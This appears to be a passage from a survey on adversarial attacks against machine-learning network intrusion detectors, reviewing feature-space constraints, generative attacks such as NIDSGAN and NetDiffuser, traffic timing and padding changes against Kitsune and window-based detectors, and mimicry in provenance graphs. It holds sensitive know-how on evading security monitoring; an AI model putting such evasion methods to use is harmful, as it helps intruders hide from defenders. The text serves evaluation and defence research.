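| Arithmetic link | 10 packets, 4,000 bytes, mean of 400 | 10 packets, 4,000 bytes, mean of 460 |
| Attacker's control | The attacker pads its own packets | The attacker sets the victim's response time |

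One-hot encoding gives each category its own feature, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest, so the entries must add up to 1. How much control the attacker has over the features depends on the threat model. For example, a flow with a shorter response time could exist, but a given attacker may be unable to produce it.

In *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino (2023) requires a record to be valid, meaning it obeys the constraints of the network, and coherent, meaning it also fits its attack class. A one-packet flow may be valid, for example, but it could not contain a password-guessing session over TCP.

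Arithmetic links between features are easy to overlook because each value can look normal on its own. A flow of 10 packets and 4,000 bytes that lasts 2 seconds has a mean packet size of 400 bytes and a rate of 2,000 bytes per second. If an attack raises only the mean to 460 bytes, the values become inconsistent. With the same packet count and duration, the total must also rise to 4,600 bytes and the rate to 2,300 bytes per second.

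These side-effect features can cancel out the benefit. With n packets and a duration of t seconds, each additional byte changes the score by approximately:

ds/db = ∂s/∂b + (1/n)·∂s/∂m + (1/t)·∂s/∂r

where b is the byte count, m the mean packet size and r the byte rate. Suppose the score falls by 0.002 for each extra byte of mean packet size, rises by 0.0005 for each extra byte per second and does not depend directly on the total. Raising only the mean to 460 appears to lower the score by 0.12. In a consistent record, the higher rate adds 0.15, so the change makes the attack 0.03 more suspicious.

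The attacker could also lengthen the flow to 2.3 seconds, which keeps the rate at 2,000 bytes per second. The score then falls by the full 0.12 if the model uses neither duration nor packets per second. A method that edits one feature at a time could miss this combination.

Evaluators can catch such contradictions by undoing the rescaling and recomputing every mean and rate from the counts and durations in the same record, with a small tolerance for rounding.

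### Masking, repair, projection and constrained search

Researchers enforce constraints in several ways, with different effects on the example flow:

| Method | Effect on the record with its mean raised to 460 |
|---|---|
| Masking | Resets the mean to 400 if the mask protects it; otherwise leaves the contradiction |
| Repair | Keeps the mean of 460 and changes the total to 4,600 and the rate to 2,300 |
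| Projection | Replaces the record with the nearest consistent one |
| Filtering | Discards the record |
| Constrained search | Considers only consistent records from the start, such as 4,600 bytes over 2 or 2.3 seconds |

Masking multiplies each entry of the change d by one or zero, using zero for protected features so that they stay the same. It works well for features the attacker cannot control. It does not enforce arithmetic relationships between features unless the mask protects every feature in the relationship or the software recomputes the derived features.

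Repairing a record can undo the evasion, as the higher rate did in the example, so the evaluator has to run the model again on the repaired record.

The result of projection depends on how the software measures distance. With the packet count and duration fixed and the other three features in their raw units, the nearest consistent record has about 4,005 bytes and a mean of 400.5, so nearly all of the change is lost. If the features are rescaled so that equal percentage changes count equally, the nearest record has 4,200 bytes and a mean of 420, which keeps a third of the change. PGD's projection is simpler because it only limits how far each feature moves and doesn't check relationships between features.

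Constrained search takes more work to set up but spends less effort on inconsistent candidates. For the example flow, the software could vary only the packet count, byte count and duration, and calculate the means and rates from them. The means and rates would then match the counts and duration in every candidate.

Vitorino's Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) derives its constraints from data by recording, for each attack class, the intervals of individual features and the combinations of values that occur together. It then uses these patterns to generate changes. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) tested the method against neural networks and random forests. The patterns could keep a protocol matched with its service, but separate intervals for total bytes and mean packet size would still allow inconsistent values.

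A2PM keeps modifying a record until the model misclassifies it or the search reaches its attempt limit. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) allowed 30 attempts, while *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15. Evaluators should report this limit, since a model may look more robust only because the search stopped sooner.

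### Filtering out invalid examples

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tested how many adversarial examples break the rules. They attacked a neural network with three hidden layers, applying seven methods to malicious records from NSL-KDD, a dataset descended from the DARPA recordings. The methods were FGSM, BIM, PGD, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and ZOO. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary lies, and ZOO estimates gradients from the model's scores.

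Up to 80.3% of the examples from a single method were invalid. Carlini-Wagner produced the smallest share of invalid examples, while FGSM, BIM and PGD were less suitable because they tend to change every feature. After filtering, what the researchers call severity fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks.

They also sent examples built against this network to other models. These are some of the severity figures before and after filtering, in per cent:

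| Target model | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 |

Grini and colleagues never define severity, which makes the reductions hard to interpret. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 examples, of which 200 are valid and 150 are both valid and successful. The success rate after filtering is 15% if it is calculated over all the examples, or 75% if it is calculated over only the valid ones. If severity is calculated over all the examples, it could not have increased for JSMA against k-nearest neighbours unless rounding during filtering turned some failed examples into successful ones.

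In Grini and colleagues' transfer results, only one of 42 combinations of model and attack had a higher severity after filtering. This contradicts their conclusion that restricting examples to valid ranges often increases the examples' impact.

They describe the filter as projecting examples onto the space of valid inputs, but the published procedure only converts the binary features to whole numbers and discards any record that still fails. It covers only TCP flows and checks protocols, services, connection flags and binary values, but not arithmetic relationships between features. A flow whose mean contradicts its other features would pass, so the true share of invalid examples could be higher than 80.3%.

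It could also be lower, depending on how the software converts the numbers. The text describes rounding binary features to the nearest whole number, which would turn a TCP value of 0.9 back into 1. The pseudocode instead casts them to integers, which in many programming languages drops the decimal part and turns 0.9 into 0. The filter would then reject a record that it might have accepted after rounding.

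Grini and colleagues also compared surrogates. When the surrogate was a convolutional network, none of the examples from PGD, FGSM, BIM or DeepFool passed the filter. Grini and colleagues suggest that more complex models may resist constrained attacks better. But the four methods searched without applying the constraints, so the result shows only that their usual output was invalid. Valid examples that fool the same network may still exist.

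The main problem with using a filter to estimate robustness is that the evaluation can miss valid evasions. Suppose the model would classify 100 modified versions of a base attack as benign, but only two of them are valid. An ordinary gradient method returns one version, probably one of the 98 invalid ones. The filter discards it and the evaluator records no successful evasion, although an attacker who searched only among valid records might have found one.

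Wagner and Soto asked whether any input is both accepted and usable, whereas filtering tests only whether one particular accepted input is usable. Filtering fairly represents an attacker who runs standard image methods without adapting them, but it underestimates one who knows the network's rules.

### Searching within the constraints

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, simulated this better-informed attacker on the NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 datasets. Their Adaptive JSMA can raise or lower each feature, and it fixes any constraint violations after every change. More than 95% of its white-box attacks succeeded, which is about the same rate as on images without such constraints.

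*Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022 journal version) illustrates the procedure with a UDP flow that uses TFTP. If the search selects FTP as the new service, the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP, which FTP requires, and sets any features that TCP does not allow to zero. It restricts later changes to features that TCP allows. The resulting combination of features is permissible, but an attack on a TFTP server is unlikely to work on an FTP server.

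The algorithm learns its constraints from the training data, allowing a feature to appear with a protocol if the two occur together in at least one record. On NSL-KDD, this allowed 112 features for TCP but only 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, a protocol for network control messages. The rule can forbid legitimate combinations that are missing from the training data, and a single faulty record is enough for it to permit an impossible one.

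Sheatsley and colleagues point out that many of NSL-KDD's timing features are derived from one another or are direct inverses, such as the shares of connections to the same service and to different services. Their constraints don't enforce these arithmetic links, so one share can change while the other stays the same. Their success rate of more than 95% may therefore include contradictory records.

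The dataset made evasion easier too. In one run, the model classified 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records as benign before any modification. The researchers excluded these and attacked the remaining 3,884, changing an average of about four features in each. The search often set the service to the chat protocol IRC and increased a count of file accesses, because both were strongly associated with benign records in NSL-KDD. A model trained on better data might not have this weakness.

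They also counted how often the search changed each feature, and in which direction, and combined the most common changes into "adversarial sketches" that could be applied to any attack. An attacker with a prepared sketch would not need to run a new search each time. Changing only three features was sometimes enough to make a model misclassify more than 80% of the test inputs.

Another experiment limited how many features the attacker could change. The researchers selected 317 attacks that the model classified with high confidence, blocked the search from changing random sets of features, and generated more than 17 million examples. The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41 original features. With five, it was still just under 50%.

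Sheatsley and colleagues infer that attackers could still evade detection without changing the features that make an attack work. But they chose the features that could be changed at random, so the five available in a given trial might include a response time that the attacker cannot set or a service that the attack depends on. They did not check whether the modified attacks would still do harm, and acknowledge that this would be difficult with such an old dataset.

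Grini and colleagues show that standard methods often produce impossible records. This is compatible with Sheatsley and colleagues' finding that a search adapted to some of the constraints can still succeed. Neither study enforced arithmetic links between features, so it remains unclear how often an attacker limited to fully consistent records would succeed.

### NIDSGAN

A generative model learns to produce new records instead of running a separate search for each one. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces a change to an attack record, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish changed records from real attack records. As both improve, the generator's output should look more like real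 attack data.

Training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_adversarial + 0.1·L_realism + 0.2·L_change

The first term is large when the target model does not classify the record as benign. The second penalises records that the discriminator can tell from real ones. The third is the average of max(0, ‖d‖ − ε) over the records, so it penalises only changes larger than ε, which was typically 0.3.

NIDSGAN enforces its constraints with a mask and with clipping. The mask protects one-hot features, features that the protocol does not allow to vary, and features considered essential to the attack type, so NIDSGAN, unlike Adaptive JSMA, cannot turn a TFTP flow into an FTP flow. NIDSGAN then clips each feature to the minimum and maximum found in the dataset for that attack class.

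Clipping treats each feature separately, so it can allow records whose features contradict each other. If one class contains flows of 3,000 to 9,000 bytes with mean packet sizes of 300 to 900 bytes, a record with 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 460 passes, even though its mean should be 400. The observed ranges also depend on how many attacks the dataset contains, and a real attacker could use values outside them. On CICIDS2017, only 5% of botnet attacks evaded detection when the change was smaller than 0.1, which Zolbayar and colleagues attribute to the small size of the class.

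The average success rates were 99% in white-box tests, 85% in black-box tests and 70% in a restricted black-box setting. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a surrogate on up to 10,000 flows labelled by the target. In the restricted setting, the attacker started with at most 740 labelled flows. Sending modified flows to the target and retraining the surrogate on the resulting labels raised the success rate on NSL-KDD by up to 22 percentage points.

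With 740 initial flows, this retraining brought the total to about 2,220 queries. At one query every ten minutes, that would take more than two weeks, and the attacker would still need a way to see the verdicts.

Zolbayar and colleagues also compared NIDSGAN with two earlier generative methods on NSL-KDD. AdvGAN came from image research and had no network constraints. IDSGAN protected some features but let the others change by any amount. All three attackers trained on about 60,000 records:

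| Method | Success without constraints | Success with NIDSGAN's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 100% | 0% |
| IDSGAN | 100% | 19% |
| NIDSGAN | 100% | 96% |

An evaluator who tested only AdvGAN would conclude that the constraints had eliminated the threat. The comparison favours NIDSGAN because its creators chose the constraints and built them into its training. That advantage also makes the comparison informative, since a determined attacker would likewise adapt the search to the constraints.

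NIDSGAN outputs feature vectors. Zolbayar and colleagues list tools that might help turn them into traffic, but left those experiments for future work.

### NetDiffuser

Kumar and colleagues designed NetDiffuser to evade both the intrusion-detection model and a separate detector for adversarial examples. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct data obscured by random noise.

NetDiffuser first selects features that it can change without disturbing many others. It calculates the correlation r between each pair of features and converts it into a distance, √(2(1 − r)). A clustering algorithm groups closely related features, and the attack changes only the ungrouped ones. There were 16 such features in UNSW-NB15, 30 in CICIDS2017 and 27 in CICDDoS2019, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks.

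Correlation is an imperfect test of independence. Two features that always move in opposite directions have r = −1 and a distance of 2, so the algorithm places them further apart than two unrelated features, whose distance is about 1.41. Correlation can also miss relationships among three features, such as total bytes, packet count and mean packet length. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changing the minimum packet length, which they treat as independent, can affect the mean.

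NetDiffuser next adds noise to a real flow record over many steps, and the diffusion model then removes it step by step. After each denoising step, NetDiffuser uses FGSM, PGD or a related gradient method to change the selected features so that the detector is more likely to misclassify the record. The next denoising step makes the record look more like the training data again. In the pseudocode, the noise affects every feature, including those that the selection was meant to protect, so the final record could differ from the original in those features too.

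The output is again a list of flow features, not packets. Kumar and colleagues remove addresses, ports and timestamps before training, so the list also lacks information needed to rebuild the traffic.

They report an attack success rate up to 29.93% higher than the baseline attacks. This figure corresponds to a difference in percentage points between NetDiffuser's FGSM version and ordinary FGSM on CICDDoS2019. The accuracy figures for that test and two others show where the difference came from:

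| Dataset and model | Before attack | After FGSM | After NetDiffuser | FGSM after MANDA | NetDiffuser after MANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | 89.12% | 16.43% | 65.71% | 62.23% | 46.84% |
| CICIDS2017, one hidden layer | 95.30% | 5.59% | 70.10% | 70.96% | 70.29% |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | 99.82% | 66.04% | 97.39% | 94.25% | 64.37% |

MANDA is a detector meant to remove adversarial examples before the remaining records reach the model. Kumar and colleagues define the attack success rate as the relative loss of accuracy after this step. On CICDDoS2019, the rate is 35.51% for NetDiffuser and 5.58% for FGSM.

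Before MANDA's filtering, NetDiffuser had lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Most of the reported success appeared after the filtering, so it shows a weakness in the combined defence but is little evidence of how well the attack fools the model. In all three tests, plain FGSM fooled the undefended model more often than NetDiffuser did. Kumar and colleagues argue that a smaller drop in accuracy attracts less attention, but an operator without reliable labels for live traffic could not measure accuracy directly.

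These success rates are also not evasion rates, because the threat model includes attacks that make benign traffic look malicious, and accuracy counts those errors together with malicious traffic classified as benign.

NetDiffuser made adversarial examples harder to recognise. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 means perfect separation of adversarial and clean records and 0.5 is no better than chance. On UNSW-NB15, the FGSM version reduced MANDA's AUC from 0.918 to 0.758 and that of a second detector, Artifact, from 0.999 to 0.502. The abstract says that NetDiffuser reduced detection by "at least 0.267", but the body of the paper gives 0.267 as the largest reduction for MANDA. Some reductions were much smaller, and in one test MANDA did slightly better against NetDiffuser.

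Most of the evidence that the records are valid comes from comparing large groups of them. On UNSW-NB15, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another, was 0.019 for NetDiffuser's FGSM version and 0.152 for ordinary FGSM. NetDiffuser also kept correlations between features closer to those in the original data. Kumar and colleagues inspected a subset of the records by hand for implausible values.

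These comparisons can miss contradictions within individual records. If every flow's mean packet size were 1% too high for its byte and packet counts, the distributions and correlations would hardly change, but every record would be impossible.

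## Modifying real traffic and host activity

An evaluator who changes packets or programs instead of feature values avoids creating records with inconsistent features. Software computes the features from actual traffic or host activity, so the mean packet size, for example, always matches the byte and packet counts. However, the evaluator cannot control the features directly and has to find changes to the packets or programs that move them in a useful direction.

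### Four constraints on a modified object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four constraints that anyone designing such changes should state in advance. They worked mainly with software, but the constraints apply equally to traffic:

| Constraint | What the evaluator specifies | Example for network traffic |
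|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes the attacker can make | Delay or pad the attacker's own packets, but not the victim's replies |
| Preserved semantics | What must stay the same, and how to test it | The same 600 passwords still reach the login service |
| Plausibility | What a person inspecting the object would accept as normal | A file transfer without long runs of meaningless bytes |
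| Robustness to preprocessing | The automatic steps before the model that the change must survive | Extra packets that remain after a filter discards malformed traffic |

Researchers have to use tests to check that a modification preserves semantics, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Checking plausibility often requires human judgement.

Evaluators can easily overlook robustness to preprocessing if they feed recordings straight into a model, skipping the steps that precede it in a working system. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Android malware detectors by Grosse and colleagues, which added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions. The malware still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could remove the additions and restore the detector's original verdict.

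Their own attack was designed around these constraints. They transplanted pieces of working code from benign Android apps into malicious ones so that the DREBIN detector would classify the result as benign. To avoid breaking the malicious part, they only added code, and they included the statements each piece needed to function. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average. The experiment shows that realistic modifications exist, but it does not show that an outsider would find them, because the simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

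### Why one feature vector can describe many different packets

The flow of 10 packets and 4,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 400 bytes. Suppose five packets have 200 bytes and five have 600, and an evaluator wants a mean of 460. Several changes would achieve it:

| Change | Packets | Total bytes | Mean | Largest packet | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4,000 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
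| Add 60 bytes to every packet | 10 | 4,600 | 460 | 660 | 200 |
| Add 150 bytes to four small packets | 10 | 4,600 | 460 | 600 | 146 |
| Add 150 bytes to four large packets | 10 | 4,600 | 460 | 750 | 263 |
| Add one packet of 1,060 bytes | 11 | 5,060 | 460 | 1,060 | 269 |

A model that uses only the packet count, total and mean would receive identical values for the three kinds of padding, but one that also uses the maximum and standard deviation might classify all three differently. The evaluator therefore cannot determine a unique set of packets from a mean of 460. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

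Side-effect features arise from the same arithmetic. Let z be the recorded traffic, T the change to it and φ the software that computes the features, so that x = φ(z). If a feature-space search recommends the change δ, the modified traffic produces:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here η contains the side effects. If δ changes only the mean, raising it by 60, and the evaluator pads every packet, η includes 600 more bytes in total, 300 more bytes per second over the two-second flow, and a maximum 60 bytes higher. With the example model whose score rises with the byte rate, these side effects outweigh the benefit and make the attack slightly more suspicious.

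Pierazzi and colleagues point out that η doesn't follow any particular gradient direction, so it can help or hurt the attacker. A feature-space search that stops just across the decision boundary leaves no margin for a harmful η. A search that goes as deep as possible into the benign region is more likely to produce an example that still evades detection after conversion into traffic, although the final score will be no better than the one the search found.

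They also prove that a successful change to the traffic can exist only if a successful change to the features exists within the feature-space constraints. This condition is not sufficient, because real traffic may be unable to produce those features. They prove that success is guaranteed if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of feature values. This second condition nearly holds for images, where each pixel can change independently, but not for flows.

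In principle, then, an evaluator could rule out evasion by real traffic by showing that no permitted feature vector evades the model. In practice, as with a worst-case test, the search may miss a vector that does, and the constraints may exclude changes that real traffic can make.

### Timing, padding, added packets and blending

Published modifications of network traffic fall into four broad families, which researchers often combine:

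| Family | Features it changes directly | Common side effects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Duration and gaps between packets | Different packet and byte rates | Timeouts and the attacker's deadline |
| Padding | Packet sizes and total bytes | Higher byte rate | The receiver has to tolerate the extra bytes |
| Added packets | Packet count, gaps and sizes | More traffic, and perhaps replies from the victim | The added packets must not disturb the connection |
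| Blending with benign activity | Many features at once | Extra traffic or a much slower attack | The attacker has to know what is normal on this network |

These changes are easier when the attacker controls the receiver. An intruder sending stolen documents to a rented server can program that server to discard padding, but someone guessing passwords has to send messages that the victim's login service will accept.

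Attackers also tend to control a program rather than individual packets. If the program sends 60 more bytes, the operating system may put them in an existing packet or create a new one. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) defines "host-space" perturbations against network detectors, a term that draws attention to the machine producing the traffic. An evaluator who edits a packet capture should at least check that a program could make the operating system send the edited packets.

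Attack traffic can blend in with benign traffic by imitating its timing. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) describe an earlier attack called TANTRA, which trains a neural network on the gaps between packets in the target network's benign traffic and then sends the attack's packets with similar gaps. TANTRA had an average evasion rate of 99.99% across eight attacks and three detectors. The attacker needs a recording of benign traffic from the protected network, and the design doesn't limit how much the timing of the attack's packets can change. A later method, DiffuPac, also requires a collection of benign traffic. It places malicious packets among related benign ones and uses a diffusion model to alter only the malicious packets.

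### Searching for traffic that evades Kitsune

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) combined timing changes with added packets. Their attacker does not know the detector's model or receive its verdicts, but can collect benign traffic from a network they control.

The attack has two steps. First, a generative adversarial network learns to produce feature vectors that resemble benign traffic and lie close to those of the original attack. These vectors serve as targets and do not have to correspond to real traffic. Second, a particle swarm, which is a set of candidate versions of the traffic, searches for packets whose features are as close as possible to the targets. In each round, every candidate moves towards the best version it has reached and the best version in the whole set.

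The search can change the time between the attack's packets and insert packets that the victim should ignore, but it never deletes or reorders the originals. Han and colleagues also limit these changes. Their looser limit lets the attacker add one packet for every two originals and make the attack last up to five times as long. Such limits make an evasion rate easier to interpret, because readers can judge whether a real attacker would accept the added traffic and delay.

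The main target was Kitsune, a detector whose neural networks learn to reconstruct normal traffic and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. The table gives the evasion rates for attackers with different knowledge of its features:

| Attack | No features known | 50% known | 75% known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 83% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
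| SSDP flood | 53% | 69% | 83% | 79% |
| Port scan | 36% | 73% | 77% | 98% |
| Brute force | 50% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| Distributed denial of service | 33% | 41% | 50% | 56% |

Knowledge of the features mattered much more for some attacks than for others. Han and colleagues play down the difference because they prefer to measure the average fall in the model's malicious score. They write that this fall was at most 20% smaller for an attacker who knew no features, but for port scans it shrank from 55% to 26%. The measure can also overstate an attack's success. For distributed denial of service, the score fell by more than 99.99%, yet Kitsune still detected nearly half of the traffic because the original score was far above the threshold. The evasion rate is the better guide because an attacker needs the score to fall below the threshold.

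Even a 99% evasion rate can leave an attack detectable. Kitsune classifies individual packets, and it originally detected about 92% of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet test. If 99.42% of those detections disappeared, roughly 43 packets would still raise alarms. Whether the organisation noticed the attack would depend on how it groups and investigates alarms, which a per-packet evasion rate does not measure.

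The main results also depend on Kitsune. Han and colleagues tested the botnet and the distributed denial-of-service attack against six classifiers with two sets of features. With Kitsune's packet-based features, the average evasion rates were about 56% for the botnet and 57% for denial of service. With flow features from CICFlowMeter, they were about 45% and 37%. In every combination, the attack did better than both random changes and an earlier white-box attack on traffic. A well-optimised white-box attack should do at least as well as one with less information, so the earlier method was probably a weak search and its results should not serve as an upper bound. Random changes were sometimes competitive. Just spreading out the botnet's packets hid 63% of the traffic from Kitsune.

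The inserted packets work because the monitor counts packets that the victim ignores. Ptacek and Newsham's insertion attacks exploited the same mismatch. A monitor that tracks the state of each connection could discard many of these packets before computing any features. Han and colleagues tested three defences, none of which filters packets. The most effective removed the 20% of features that the attack could manipulate most easily, and cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases.

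The attack also works offline, on complete recordings, which Han and colleagues modified and replayed in a test network. They report that the replayed attacks still had their effect. An attacker on a live connection, however, has to choose each packet's timing before knowing how the victim will respond, and other people's traffic can alter some of the features.

### Adv-Bot, ETA and the attacker's data

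Adv-Bot, an attack Debicha and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the features an infected machine can influence most directly. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, it manipulates a connection's duration, packet count and byte count by changing the timing, adding or holding back packets, and expanding or compressing the data. Rules keep the features consistent with one another and with the protocol. The attacker trains surrogate models on recorded traffic, then sends the resulting botnet traffic past the real detector without querying it.

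The choice of three controllable quantities is sensible and avoids many of the problems of editing dozens of features separately. The assumption that the attacker has half of the target's training data is harder to defend because, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out, nobody could collect that much labelled data just by listening to traffic from infected machines. An evaluator could measure the effect of this assumption by repeating the test with 10%, 1% and none of the target's data, replacing the rest with traffic from another network.

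elShehaby and Matrawy are inconsistent about whether such attacks remain harmful. Their summary table credits Adv-Bot with preserving all the intended malicious behaviour, but elsewhere they write that existing attacks on real traffic have not been evaluated for this. A rule that keeps the byte count consistent with the packet count cannot show that a bot still receives and carries out its orders.

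In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to make surrogates more useful against unfamiliar models. They argue that adversarial examples built on a neural network often fail against decision trees, which are common in intrusion detection. Their attack, ETA, therefore uses a surrogate that combines both kinds of model. Because decision trees have no usable gradient, ETA estimates one by making small changes to the input and measuring how the surrogate's output changes.

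ETA also restricts which features it changes. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's decision, using a method from cooperative game theory that divides the credit for a result among the players who produced it. It then measures how much the output changes when that feature does. The search concentrates on features that are both important and sensitive, because different models tend to rely on the same ones. Finally, ETA projects its examples into a region defined by constraints on real traffic.

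Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 70% across two datasets and two sets of features, which they describe as a 30% improvement over four recent methods. They assume that the attacker has part of the target's training data and knows some of the features it uses, arguing that defenders often train on public collections of malicious traffic and use freely available extraction software. This assumption is more plausible for an organisation that uses these resources than for one that trains on its own traffic.

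Their projection step can enforce only the constraints that someone has written down. To judge a result such as ETA's as a test of real traffic, an evaluator would need to obtain the modified packets and extract their features again. If the second set of features differs from the first, η is not zero and the original success rate no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the fragile features alone and still obtained high accuracy. They conclude that defenders cannot take this accuracy as evidence that the models learned anything essential about the attacks, as with the shortcut learning in CICIDS2017.

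### Blind padding under concept drift

*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) studies blind padding by an attacker who does not know whether the model suffers from concept drift, that is, whether traffic has changed since training and made the model less accurate. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, infected machines inside an organisation add 1 to 100 random bytes to UDP packets and some TCP packets, then correct the checksums so that receivers do not reject the packets.

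Padding could lower the detection rate of a drifting model, but some changes raised it. The researchers present the combination of drift and blind changes as an open problem, not as a reliable way to evade detection.

In the example flow, random padding would backfire for the same reason as adding 60 bytes to every packet. It would raise the byte rate along with the mean, and the higher byte rate would outweigh the benefit of the higher mean. elShehaby and Matrawy add that the effect of blind changes varies widely between models and that some changes make no statistically significant difference.

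Drift can also be mistaken for the effect of an attacker's changes. Suppose a new model detects 95% of attacks of a certain type. A year later, it detects 80% of unmodified attacks and 70% of those with padding added. An evaluator who compared 95% with 70% would attribute a loss of 25 percentage points to padding, although drift caused 15 of them. The evaluator needs modified and unmodified versions of the same attacks from the same period. Because the padding is random, the evaluator should also pad each attack several times with different random values.

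### Moving packets across time windows

Many industrial monitoring systems divide traffic into short time windows and compute features for each one. Ennaji and colleagues' phantom-state attack exploits this by changing only the timing of the attack's own packets. The altered windows give the detector a false picture of the network, which is the "phantom state" in the name. The attacker needs no queries, surrogate model, or recording of benign traffic.

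Suppose a flow has packets at 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 and 3.9 seconds, and each window lasts two seconds. The first two windows contain two packets each. Delaying the second packet by just over 0.1 seconds leaves one packet in the first window and three in the second, which changes the counts, byte totals and gaps in both. The attack shifts a packet only if the shift exceeds neither the normal variation in the flow's timing nor a general limit of between 0.1 and 1 second. The attacker has to guess how long the windows are and when they start.

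Ennaji and colleagues tested 14 attack categories from two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, repeating each test with five random splits of the data. These are some of the average success rates with a limit of 1 second:

| Dataset and attack | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
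| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |

The attack had almost no effect on four of the seven ToN-IoT categories with enough traffic to test. A fifth had too few flows for a firm conclusion. The attack's high success rate on the two DataSense denial-of-service categories may be inflated by how evasion is counted. These denial-of-service attacks hold connections open with very little traffic, so many windows contain only a few packets, and moving them can leave a window empty. The software then produces no record for that window, and the success rate counts it as evasion.

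Suppose the model originally detects 100 windows. The attack empties 60 of them and changes the verdict to benign in 10 of the remaining 40. The success rate is 70% if empty windows count as successes and 25% if they are excluded. Ennaji and colleagues recognise the problem and say they report both figures, but their table of results by category gives only one. Neither figure shows whether the attack escaped detection, because packets moved out of one window reappear in a neighbouring one, where they may still raise an alarm. An evaluator should therefore also count the flows in which the model detected no windows.

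Larger shifts were easier to detect. In a test on the backdoor attack, four timing-anomaly detectors together missed 84% of the modified traffic when the limit was 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when it was 1 second. The high success rates in the table come from the larger limit.

The published procedure could also reorder packets, although Ennaji and colleagues state that it preserves their order. The algorithm moves each packet separately towards its nearest window boundary. In the example, it could delay the packet at 1.9 seconds and advance the one at 2.1 seconds, reversing their order. A sender also cannot advance a packet that depends on a reply it has not yet received. Ennaji and colleagues include a variant that only delays packets, which is the safer choice for an evaluator.

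Their plausibility check, which looks for windows whose packet count, duration and gaps are inconsistent, flagged between 3% and 15% of the modified backdoor windows and up to 48% of the ransomware windows. This result is also odd, because features computed from a real list of packet times are always consistent. The researchers mention edge cases in windows with few packets, which suggests that the check raises false alarms and needs to be run on unmodified traffic for comparison.

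### Mimicry in provenance graphs

On a host, the attacker changes what programs do. Provenance-based detectors seem harder to fool than the system-call detector that Wagner and Soto studied. An attacker can pad a sequence of system calls with calls that do nothing, but a provenance graph links processes to files and connections, so even a pointless file read adds a link.

Those extra links can also help hide an attack. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues used mimicry against detectors of this kind by adding activity typical of benign processes around an attack while leaving the attack's own steps in place. As in the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker only adds things. Adding is often the only option because an intruder who cannot alter the log cannot remove recorded events.

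Suppose a process performs ten actions, two of which are suspicious: it reads a payroll file and connects to an outside server. If a detector summarises each process by the proportions of its different actions, adding 90 ordinary file reads lowers the suspicious share from 20% to 2%. If the detector instead scores the path from the payroll file through the process to the outside server, the added reads do not change that path. The same mimicry can therefore defeat one detector and have no effect on another, depending on how each reduces the graph to features.

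Added activity has side effects here as well. Starting an ordinary program also loads its libraries, reads its settings and may open connections, and each of these events adds nodes and links. An unusual number of file reads may itself look suspicious. Some systems merge repeated events to save space, so 90 reads of one file could become a single link and no longer disguise the attack. Reads of 90 different files would stay separate but would look stranger for most programs.

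Inserting benign-looking links into an existing graph is the easiest way to test mimicry but also the least convincing, because the edited graph can contain a process that reads a file it has no permission to open or acts before anything has started it. There is no known dataset of real recordings, so an evaluator who wants realistic examples has to run the attack and the added activity together on a test machine, record the events, and build a new graph from them.

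## Checking that a modified example is still the same attack

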